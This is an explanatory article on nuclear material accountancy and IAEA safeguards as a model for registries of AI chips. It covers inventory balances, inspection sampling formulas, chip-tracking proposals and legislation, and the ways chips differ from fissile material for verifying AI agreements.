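# Nuclear material accountancy and IAEA safeguards as a model for AI chip registries

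## How does nuclear accountancy work, and what would a chip registry record?

Nuclear material accountancy means recording how much uranium, plutonium and thorium a country holds, where it is and how the amounts change, and checking those records against the material itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses it to find out whether governments are secretly taking material from civilian nuclear programmes to build weapons. A chip registry would similarly record the location of each AI chip, the specialised data-centre processor on which companies train and run large AI models. In 2023 two researchers explored whether states could verify AI agreements by tracking these chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looked for lessons in the nuclear record, while Yonadav Shavit worked on a technical method for checking the chips.

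The legal basis for those accounts is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reproduces the main clauses of the 1972 model text for these agreements. The stated objective of safeguards is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and accountancy is the fundamental means of achieving it. A state may also accept an Additional Protocol,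 which gives the IAEA wider access to look for undeclared material.

### The accounting cycle

The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) defines a material balance area as one where the quantity of material in every transfer in or out can be determined, and where the total stock inside can be determined when necessary. A large processing plant may have several areas, each with its own balance.

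The operator logs every change in the inventory between stocktakings. Additions include imports, deliveries from other areas in the same country, and plutonium that a reactor breeds. Removals include exports, shipments, measured waste, accidental losses, and material that a reactor burns up or that decays in storage. Each transfer also requires a comparison of the sender's and receiver's figures. If the sender lists 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg.

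At the end of the period, normally a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by counting and measuring everything in the area. The balance then closes with one equation:

MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory, the amount that should be there, minus the amount the operator finds. Suppose an area opened the year with 500 kg, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg. Its book inventory is 520 kg. If the operator finds 517 kg, MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means that the area seems to have gained material.

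Each state must run its own system of accounting and control, so the national authority supervises the operators and reports their figures to the IAEA. These reports cover inventory changes, the physical inventory and the overall balance. IAEA inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, calculate the book inventory themselves, and visit at or soon after the stocktaking to count, weigh and sample. They then test whether measurement error could explain the material unaccounted for (MUF). Under the model agreement, the technical result is a statement of the MUF for each area over the period, with its limits of accuracy.

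Inspectors are absent for most of the year, and measuring everything again at each visit would be slow and expensive, so they use seals and cameras to carry an earlier count forward. After verifying the fuel in a container, an inspector closes it with a seal designed so that nobody can open or replace it without leaving evidence. Simple seals have an identity number and distinctive markings on the body. Electronic seals monitor a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and log each opening. If the seal, its fastening and the container are all intact at the next visit, the earlier result still stands. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

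Some power reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, so in some years the core stays shut. Inspectors then rely on the seal and the operator's loading records to account for the fuel inside, and verify it at the next opening. If a seal is broken or the camera footage has a gap, inspectors can no longer rely on the earlier count and the IAEA verifies the material again, though neither event shows that anyone has removed material.

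### Quantities, deadlines and probabilities

In 1972, "timely" and "significant" had no numerical definitions. An advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers as provisional guidelines in 1977, and the IAEA adopted them. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components, assuming it has already built and tested the rest of the weapon.

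| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more U-235), unirradiated | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

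The timeliness goals appear in the agency's earlier *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), which also allows longer goals where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material. The same edition gives figures for detection probability, the chance that safeguards would reveal a diversion of a given size if one had occurred. The IAEA set it at 90% where it wanted a high level and 20% where a low level was enough. It usually held the probability of a false alarm to 5% or less.

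Critics consider several of these figures too lax. Cochran argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large, citing estimates that a technically capable state could make a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium. He also pointed out that a one-month detection goal is of little use when conversion takes seven to ten days. Raising the probability of detection with the same instruments also produces more false alarms, and Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) warn in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that operators who hear too many alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

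### Bulk material and countable items

How well accountancy meets these goals depends on the form of the material. In a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, the material moves through pipes and tanks as liquid and powder. Nobody can count it, so every entry in the books is a measurement that has some error.

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the value the IAEA lists for plutonium reprocessing, the standard deviation of MUF is 80 kg. This measures how far MUF typically falls from zero when nothing is missing. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors have to set their alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss raises the expected MUF by the same amount, so the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations to trigger the alarm 95% of the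 time. The smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect is therefore 3.29 × 80 kg, or 263 kg, about 33 significant quantities.

Stealing a single significant quantity (8 kg) from this plant would raise the chance of an alarm at the annual balance only from 5% to about 6%.

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) traces the formula to a relaxed standard that the IAEA once used because it could not meet its own goal of detecting one significant quantity. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same formula to calculate a detectable loss of 246 kg for the large Japanese plant at Rokkasho. These figures describe accountancy alone, with one stocktaking a year. By the same formula, weekly balances would lower the detectable loss at the example plant to about 5 kg, because the plant handles only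 about 154 kg in a week. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate much of the material while it is still in the pipes. Seals and cameras help less here than in a storage facility because, as Kuperman and colleagues observe, they cannot cover many parts of a plant full of pipes, valves and pumps.

Most MUF has an innocent cause, but it can still be hard to resolve. At a Japanese plant making fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. The system for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of around 15%, so even if all 69 kg was in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. Lyman reports that the operator eventually spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment,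 and in November 1996 announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

Fuel assemblies are much easier to account for. An assembly is a sealed bundle of fuel rods that stays whole while it is at a reactor or in storage, so inspectors can count the assemblies, read their identity numbers and use instruments to check that they match the records. The expected MUF is zero. The IAEA investigates any other figure, even a single missing assembly, because it could mean a mistake or diversion. Two spent assemblies from a common type of reactor hold about one significant quantity of plutonium.

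AI chips are items in this sense. They leave the factory as separate objects, don't get stuck in pipes as bulk nuclear material can, and can each carry their own number. An account of 100,000 chips should balance exactly, whereas a 1% measurement error would make the total uncertain by 1,000. Nuclear accountancy's best-documented weakness, its poor performance in bulk plants, therefore has almost no bearing on a chip registry.

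The remaining risk is deception. In a bulk plant, a diverter can keep accurate records and hope that measurement error hides the loss. This doesn't work with countable items, so the diverter has to falsify something. The IAEA lists the usual methods: false records, dummy items in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another site during an inspection. It also warns that an operator can invent entries, such as waste and losses, to make the accounts balance. For chips, the equivalent would be a false report that a processor had failed and been scrapped.

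### What a chip registry would hold

Of the staged plans, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes such a registry in the most detail. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced AI chip, and the registry would record its ownership from fabrication to data centre to destruction. Checking the entries against the hardware would also require knowing each chip's type and location. Together, these requirements give six fields, each with a rough nuclear equivalent.

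| Field | What it would contain | Nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number unique to the chip, digital or on the chip itself | Item or batch identity |
| Type | Model and generation | Material type and description |
| Owner | The company or agency answerable for the chip | Facility operator |
| Location | The data centre, warehouse or laboratory | Material balance area |
| Transfers | Date, sender and receiver of each move | Inventory change report |
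| Destruction | Date and evidence of scrapping | Measured waste or recorded loss |

Belfield would leave ordinary computing out of the registry. Belfield and co-authors estimate that the chips it would cover make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

What a registry can prove depends largely on who keeps it and why. A national registry supporting export controls would help a government see whether chips its companies sold abroad have reached prohibited buyers. The government can compel its companies to report, and it treats smugglers and careless resellers as the adversaries. An international registry supporting a treaty would have to establish whether each member state holds the chips it has declared. Its auditors would need a right to enter sites, and they would have to allow for the possibility that a government and its companies falsify records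 together. Nuclear safeguards have both layers, with the state keeping accounts for its own purposes and the IAEA verifying them on behalf of everyone else.

Belfield's plan moves from one to the other in four phases, under an agreement called the Secure Chips Agreement. In the first, the United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identifier and open the registry. At a minimum, six companies would report to it: the chip designer NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would capture the main flow of chips at little cost, but if NVIDIA sold chips to anyone outside the group, its report of the sale would be the last entry for those chips unless the buyer reported too. The second phase addresses this with random audits from factories to data centres and a chain of custody, in which the latest recorded holder is responsible for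 a chip that goes missing. The third requires security features on the chips, which could include a way to confirm their location. The registry comes to serve something like a treaty only in the fourth phase, when an international AI agency would set safeguards and states outside it could not accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

The NPT brought in most of the states whose nuclear programmes the IAEA inspects, whereas Belfield thinks the AI agency would more likely than not consist of American allies without China. Its accounts would then not cover the main target of current export controls.

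In early December 2026 the Secure Chips Agreement was still a proposal, and the closest US equivalent to its first phases was a bill, the Chip Security Act. Introduced in Congress in May 2025, it would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence authorisation act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The proposed methods were inspections, company statements, and signals used to infer a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had agreed privately, but never in writing, that the company could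 track its chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination among the acceptable mechanisms (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Of the bill's options, this is the closest to nuclear practice. An inventory needs a list to count against, so choosing it would require some form of registry. However, the Commerce Department would make the choice and could settle on location signals instead. It would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which applies to chips that go to a foreign country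 or change hands within one, but not to chips that stay in the United States.

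## How could inspectors check a chip registry with nuclear methods?

The on-site audits in the Chip Security Act would need a procedure for deciding which chips to examine, how many, and what else to watch. Baker worked one out in an appendix to the 2023 paper, which is more broadly about how hard AI agreements would be to verify and what states could do beforehand to make verification easier. Baker studied three groups of nuclear agreements: non-proliferation treaties such as the NPT, the American–Soviet (later American–Russian) limits on missiles and bombers, and the bans on nuclear tests. Baker concluded that if states made two preparations, the foreseeable problems in verifying rules on training large models with specialised chips would be reduced to ones that states had already managed in nuclear arms control.

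The first step in preparing for inspections is to develop private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, so that an inspector can confirm a chip complies without learning its owner's secrets. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with warheads. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country opened the front of a missile but laid a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

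The second preparation is to set up an incomplete system early, with legal powers that let it grow. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors, then expanded to the other declared facilities during the 1960s. When the agency tightened its methods in the 1990s, changes that needed only a majority vote took effect years sooner than those that national legislatures had to ratify.

Baker did this research mainly as an independent contractor for OpenAI, which would be subject to such rules. The chip-accounting scheme shows that inspectors could adapt known methods to chips, but Baker states that it is not a policy proposal.

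The nuclear record behind this optimism contains few tests. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest IAEA system, which combines a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol, but also no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never attempted them. Inspections may well have deterred them and others, but the record can't show how often inspectors would have caught a serious attempt.

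### A chip's path through the checks

Baker's hypothetical treaty would require each state to report the identifier, specification and location of every cutting-edge AI chip, and of the machines that make them. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, storage sites, data centres and destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Having a chip anywhere else would violate the treaty, whatever the chip was computing.

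The operator of a fabrication plant might make more chips than it reports. Instruments on the production machines would count the output, much as the IAEA installs unattended item counters in areas that are unsafe for people. Inspectors would also compare the plant's purchases of materials with its reported production, and look for undeclared machines and hidden rooms. The IAEA checks the layout of nuclear plants for the same reason, during and after construction.

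For the plant's perimeter, the scheme borrows from the system the United States and the Soviet Union used to monitor three missile assembly plants on each other's territory. Thirty monitors lived and worked near each plant. A fence and sensors ensured that large objects left only through a few gates, where the monitors could measure or X-ray them. The monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but guards at a chip plant would have to check small objects too.

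Cameras and GPS devices would monitor chips in transit, serving the same purpose as the seals and cameras used for nuclear material. If this monitoring failed, checks at the destination would still reveal missing chips, because the receiver could not present them.

In one check at data centres and storage sites, inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips. The United States and the Soviet Union used serial numbers to detect the diversion of missiles, and the IAEA uses them to track fuel assemblies. An operator might claim that a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere, so Baker suggests requiring each site to keep a chip for a minimum period after delivery. The IAEA has a similar rule for nuclear material at some plants, to give inspectors time to arrive.

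Inspectors would also check in the other direction, from the hardware to the register. They would count the chips in the server rooms, read some of the identifiers and look them up in the register, and search rooms that supposedly contain no chips. Meanwhile, colleagues would watch the exits, as inspectors could under the 1991 START I treaty, so that the operator couldn't move chips out during the inspection. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

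An owner's last opportunity to divert chips is to report falsely that they were scrapped. To prevent this, inspectors would watch the destruction and leave recording equipment behind. The precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under supervision. Baker suggests storing old chips until they are obsolete instead, although the storage site would need guarding.

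### How independent are the layers?

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against large numbers of chips being held at undeclared locations. There would be at least two checks on every way of getting chips there, at least two more on every way of keeping or using them there, and a fifth layer of human sources, such as whistleblowers. Inspections, cameras and human sources would provide three layers of defence against tampering with chips at known sites.

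Five layers catch far more violations if they fail independently. Suppose each would catch a violation half the time. About 3% of violations would then escape all five if the layers are independent, but half would escape if any trick that defeats one layer defeats them all.

The layers in this scheme are only partly independent. Convincing forged identifiers would undermine both directions of the data-centre inspection. Nearly every stage uses cameras, so a state that learned to feed them false pictures would weaken several layers at once. The host state also controls inspectors' access to every site. Human sources depend least on the other layers, because an engineer who knows about a diversion can report it even if the equipment misses it. Baker judged some combinations of checks to be at least 90% likely to detect a violation, but nobody has tried them on chips.

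Two years later Baker adopted a stricter definition. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reserve the word "layer" for a set of methods that could verify a whole agreement alone and is largely independent of the other sets. They divide verification into four tasks:

- confirm that declared chips did the work their owners claim;
- confirm that this work obeys the rules;
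- confirm that the declared chips did no other large-scale work;
- confirm that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips.

Their six layers are security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device outside them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

By this definition, the five layers of 2023 no longer count as layers, because they all serve the fourth task. Random checks on the location and ownership of chips, from manufacture to destruction, remain one method for that task. Baker and colleagues treat cameras, checks on building design and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements, because they consider such methods too limited in scope or think a determined state could get round them.

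They also point out that a rational violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing missing chips but only a 30% chance of noticing forbidden work on declared ones, the whole system would be about 30% effective, and better accounting would not raise that figure. Baker and colleagues now describe a registry of individual chips as helpful but not strictly necessary, since owners could declare whole clusters instead. Chip accounting would be enough, though, if a treaty only capped the total computing power that each party could own. Inspectors would need declarations of ownership and good evidence that nobody was hiding more chips, but they would not need to know what the chips were doing.

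### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Suppose that a register lists N chips and that M of them are missing. A single random check fails to reveal this with probability 1 − M/N, so a series of k checks fails with probability (1 − M/N)^k. Inspectors choose k to make this equal to 1 − p, where p is the probability of detection they want. If they repeat the exercise F times a year, the number of checks they need each year, n, is given by Baker's formula:

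n = F · ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula treats inspectors as if they might pick the same chip twice, which slightly overstates the number of checks needed.

Take a register of 20.2 million chips. This is a realistic scale for the world stock, given that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. With one round of checks a year and the IAEA's high detection probability of 90%, inspectors would need:

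- about 460 checks if 100,000 chips are missing;
- about 4,650 if 10,000 are missing;
- about 46,500 if 1,000 are missing.

Large diversions can therefore be detected with few checks, but each tenfold reduction in size requires about ten times as many. Faster detection also requires more checks. With one round a year, a diversion could go unnoticed for many months, and monthly rounds would raise the yearly total from 4,650 checks to about 55,800.

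The calculation also assumes that the register contains no innocent errors. Suppose one entry in a thousand is wrong because a technician replaced a failed board and forgot to report it. In 4,650 checks, inspectors would expect to find four or five of these errors, but only two or three of the 10,000 diverted chips. They would have to investigate every mismatch, and an operator could hide theft among plausible mistakes. Prompt reporting of repairs would therefore matter as much as sample size.

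Inspectors can test whether the register is correct by sampling chips from it and checking that they are in their listed locations. This cannot show that the register is complete, because an unregistered chip has no chance of being selected. Searches that start from the hardware could find unlisted chips, but only at sites that inspectors already know about.

This limit matters even more when the aim is to find out what the chips have been doing, as in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In that design, software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the AI model in its memory and record a digital fingerprint of that copy. The owner would keep a record of the data and settings behind each training run. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, look for tampering and test whether the fingerprints matched the owner's records. Examining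 one chip from a forbidden run could be enough to expose the run.

Inspectors therefore have to sample from all the chips that could have been used in a forbidden run. If a company owned 110,000 chips, declared 100,000 and used the other 10,000 for such a run, every log that inspectors read would show no violation. To prevent this, Shavit would count all chips by monitoring production at advanced fabrication plants, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Governments would then track the silicon wafers through cutting and packaging, under a chain of custody like the one in Belfield's plan, and enter each finished chip in a directory of owners. The same random inspections would check the directory. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already on the market in 2023, and Shavit warns that governments might not be able to find or upgrade many of them.

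Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the system would need. Theיestimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as NVIDIA's H100, then the company's leading processor. Inspectors would be looking for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy only about 1,300 of these chips for a month. Catching it within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

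### What would the checks cost, and who could require them?

Baker used three rough measures to compare the burden of inspecting chips with what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The first was the number of inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker estimated that there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, so the same number of inspections would allow several visits to each per year.

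The second was the number of items examined. Baker estimated that IAEA inspectors check about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories, as well as 25,000 seals. For AI, Baker assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips, far above production at the time, and a violation that required 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then need to make between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year.

The third measure was lost production. Nuclear energy sales made up 0.4% of gross world product, so inspections that stopped each plant for two days a year would cost about 0.002% of it. For chips, Baker assumed that a violation would need 10,000 chips and that each check would put 100 chips out of use for a day. Even if AI chips generated all of gross world product, a deliberately extreme assumption, the loss would be about 0.006%. This estimate leaves out any interruption at the fabrication plants,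 which could raise the cost considerably.

The assumed stock of 2.5 billion chips still looks very cautious. A stock of 20.2 million is less than 1% of that, and the same range of violations would require only 460 to 4,650 checks. On Baker's assumption about interruptions, 4,650 checks would take up 465,000 chip-days. At $2 an hour for an H100, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, that is about $22 million a year, whereas 0.006% of world product is more than $6 billion.

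Taking 100 chips out of use for a day loses 2,400 chip-hours if the other chips keep running. But the chips in a large training run work in step, and Shavit notes that pausing one can hold up the rest. If a run on 100,000 chips stopped, it would lose 2,400 chip-hours in less than a minute and a half. Inspectors could avoid this by waiting for scheduled maintenance, but that would give the operator warning of the inspection.

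The other weak assumption is the size of a violation. Baker's reference point was a Google model trained on about 6,000 chips for two months. As chips and algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to train an equally capable model. If 1,000 chips were enough for a serious violation, inspectors would need to make ten times as many checks as they would if it took 10,000, and would cause ten times the interruption.

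Even an inexpensive inspection requires a body with the authority to demand it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, matched 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI and rated the feasibility of each. A public database of open-source information scored high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies scored in the middle. The closest equivalent to a chip registry, the hardware inventory report, scored low. This is a confidential list of the chips and other equipment in a data centre, modelled on the inventory lists that nuclear facilities submit. Krawec considers the idea sound but points out that no central body has the power to make companies report.

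The score is low more because inspectors lack authority than because they lack technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had physical access to data centres. A national government can give its own inspectors that access by law, so Krawec's rating applies less to a domestic registry like the one Belfield proposes for the first phase. An international inspectorate would need each state's consent before it could examine any chips there.

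## Which differences between chips and fissile material matter?

If inspectors had legal access to AI chips, they could count them much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. But chips differ from fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb) in several ways that affect how much inspectors could learn from the count.

Baker compared the two fields in another appendix to the 2023 paper and found six similarities. Both rely on equipment with peaceful and dangerous uses. Both involve companies as well as governments, secrets that their owners want to protect, and agreements that might bind two states or many. In both, a state might try hard to hide a violation, and verified accounts of a physical input can help expose it.

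Baker also listed four differences. Nuclear weapons had shown their destructive power before negotiations began, whereas some AI risks were still speculative in 2023. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect, but AI has no obvious counterpart. AI inspectors may have to judge what software and hardware are doing, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do. Finally, the chip supply chain is more concentrated. Baker left open how much inspection AI agreements would require and how much confidential information inspectors would need to see.

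Some of these points affect whether states would sign an agreement more than whether a registry would work. For instance, a register of chip locations would reveal where a country's data centres are, but Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons.

### Production and identity

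Concentrated chip production is the strongest point in a registry's favour. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced logic chips, with Samsung and Intel as its main competitors. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Belfield compares this supply chain with the equipment and materials covered by the export controls of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

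A registry could therefore record nearly every new chip at the factory, before it could go missing. Having few suppliers also makes cross-checking possible. If a chip model uses six stacks of memory, a company that bought 600,000 stacks should be able to account for about 100,000 chips. Both measures depend on the producing countries taking part. China already makes its own AI chips, although less advanced ones, and a registry run by the United States and its allies would miss them from the start.

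Another advantage of chips is that they can have unique identifiers, and the IAEA already keeps a register of numbered objects for its own equipment. In June 2025 the register held about 55,600 active items across the agency's offices and 59 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Staff can remotely check off field instruments that have a data link to headquarters, but the agency still lists "reducing unverified assets" as an improvement it has to make. Some chip owners would also have reason to lie, and a register of 20.2 million chips would be about 360 times as long as the IAEA's.

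### Dual use and remote use

Baker counts dual use as a similarity, but Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, treat it as a central difference. They argue that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so there are hard lines between peaceful and military use. AI systems have no such line, since a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

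The line between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology is not always clear. Japan, for example, built the Rokkasho plant to separate plutonium for civilian fuel. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* adds that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements about where the line lay, and that states settled these disagreements through political, legal and technical negotiation.

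Baker is right that both technologies are dual-use, and the critics are right that this causes more trouble for AI. Instruments can show whether a uranium sample is above or below any enrichment limit that states set. IAEA inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 on site at enrichment plants, and the IAEA has received a system that measures both the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in whole cylinders unattended. A reading of 4% indicates reactor fuel, and 90% indicates material fit for a bomb. No similar measurement of an AI chip would show whether it had spent the past month on permitted work or on a forbidden training run. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same point about whole data centres, where inspectors would find no physical trace separating permitted from prohibited computation.

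Misusing a chip also doesn't change the number of chips in the inventory. To make a bomb from civilian plutonium, a state has to remove the plutonium, and the accounts will show a loss if the measurements are accurate enough. A chip can run prohibited computations for a month and then return to permitted ones without leaving its rack. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself.

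Dual use therefore does not make a chip count less accurate, but it limits what anyone can conclude from an accurate count. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds checks on how chips are used, including on-site inspectors and declarations of each operator's workloads. If the treaty's inspectorate could not rule out prohibited work on some chips, their operator would have to switch them off.

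It also makes inspections harder to target. The IAEA works out how each state could obtain a weapon and how long each route would take, then concentrates on the shorter routes and the more sensitive materials. Chip inspectors could prioritize faster chips and larger clusters, but the register would give them no reason to inspect one cluster before another of the same size and type.

Remote access creates a different gap. A government needs physical possession of plutonium to make a bomb, but a company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. The registry would list the correct owner and address without showing who was using the chips. This matters a great deal for export controls, because a prohibited buyer could obtain computing power without any chip crossing a border. Belfield suggests that states running a registry should also collect and share limited, aggregated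 information about data centres and cloud-computing jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison with banks, which are also intermediaries for regulated activity. On that model, the registry would identify the cloud provider, which would be responsible for knowing who its customers are.

Once a model is trained, it can be moved without the chips. Klyman and Piliero point out that other countries can fairly easily notice transfers of reactors, fuel or centrifuges, whereas very little can stop the spread of an openly released model. A chip registry could at best help establish who had the means to train it.

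### Physical traces

Environmental sampling gives nuclear inspectors evidence that does not depend on an operator's accounts. Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium release distinctive particles, and inspectors collect dust that may contain them. The samples go to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna or to others in its network, several of which are developing methods to determine a uranium particle's age. An operator whose accounts balance may still have to explain a particle that does not match the work it declared.

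Unlike fissile material, chips shed nothing that identifies them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that border detectors cannot pick them out in a shipment because they aren't radioactive. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat, but a crate of unused chips does neither. This lack of traces matters little for checking declared chips, which inspectors can look at. It is a much bigger problem for finding undeclared chips, where a registry most needs evidence from outside its own records.

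### Scale and turnover

The IAEA's workload has changed little since the years Baker used for comparison. It carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2024 it carried out a similar number at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That is still more sites than the number of large data centres Baker estimated, although his estimate may now be too low because of the building boom since 2023.

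A registry would contain far more objects than the IAEA's inventory lists, but scale favours chips when measured by the share of the stock that would have to go missing for a serious violation. An older IAEA tally, in a presentation published by the American Nuclear Society, gives 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, so losing one means losing about one part in 213,000. If a serious violation required 10,000 chips, that would be one part in 2,020 of a stock of 20.2 million, and inspectors would be looking for a loss about 100 times larger in proportion. If 1,000 chips were enough, the loss would still be about ten times larger in proportion.

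The difference in lifetime between chips and fissile material makes a chip registry easier in some ways and harder in others. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a kilogram loses less than 0.2 g in five years. Almost all of the plutonium-239 that a state hid in 1970 would still exist today.

AI chips are useful for years at most. In 2025 Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These periods are accounting estimates, and an owner can keep old chips running for as long as the work is worth the electricity. The useful life may be shorter still at the leading edge, and Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them uncompetitive within years or even months.

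This helps a registry that starts late. Suppose 500,000 chips, about 2.5% of a stock of 20.2 million, are untracked when the registry opens. If the world's computing power doubled every year and no more chips escaped, the untracked chips' share of that power would fall below 0.1% within five years, even if all of them still worked.

That reasoning applies to an owner trying to keep up with the leading companies. It is less reassuring if the concern is a specific dangerous capability, such as helping to design a weapon. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a model with that capability each year, after five years 1,000 old chips could do what once took 32,000.

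Turnover also makes the register harder to maintain. If chips last five years and the stock stays at 20.2 million, about 4 million chips would be added and 4 million removed each year, and any removal could be a false report of scrapping. If the registry stopped recording new chips for two years, it would be missing about 40% of the stock, and these would be the newest and fastest chips.

### Why chips have no significant quantity

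Critics dispute the 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium, but the physics that determines how much a bomb needs has stayed the same. Nobody could set an equivalent number of chips, because both the computation a chip can do and the computation a dangerous model requires keep changing.

The same training result could require very different numbers of chips. On Shavit's assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024, would occupy about 39,000 H100s for a month. Chips three times as fast would reduce the number to 13,000. If a better algorithm then halved the work, 6,500 would be enough, and a developer willing to wait two months would need only 3,250, a twelfth of the original number.

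The developer could also divide the chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe one approach to verification, which is to locate all the AI hardware, exclude facilities too small for a large training run and check the rest. They warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could defeat this by combining clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips. Eight such sites would have enough H100s for the run of 10²⁶ operations.

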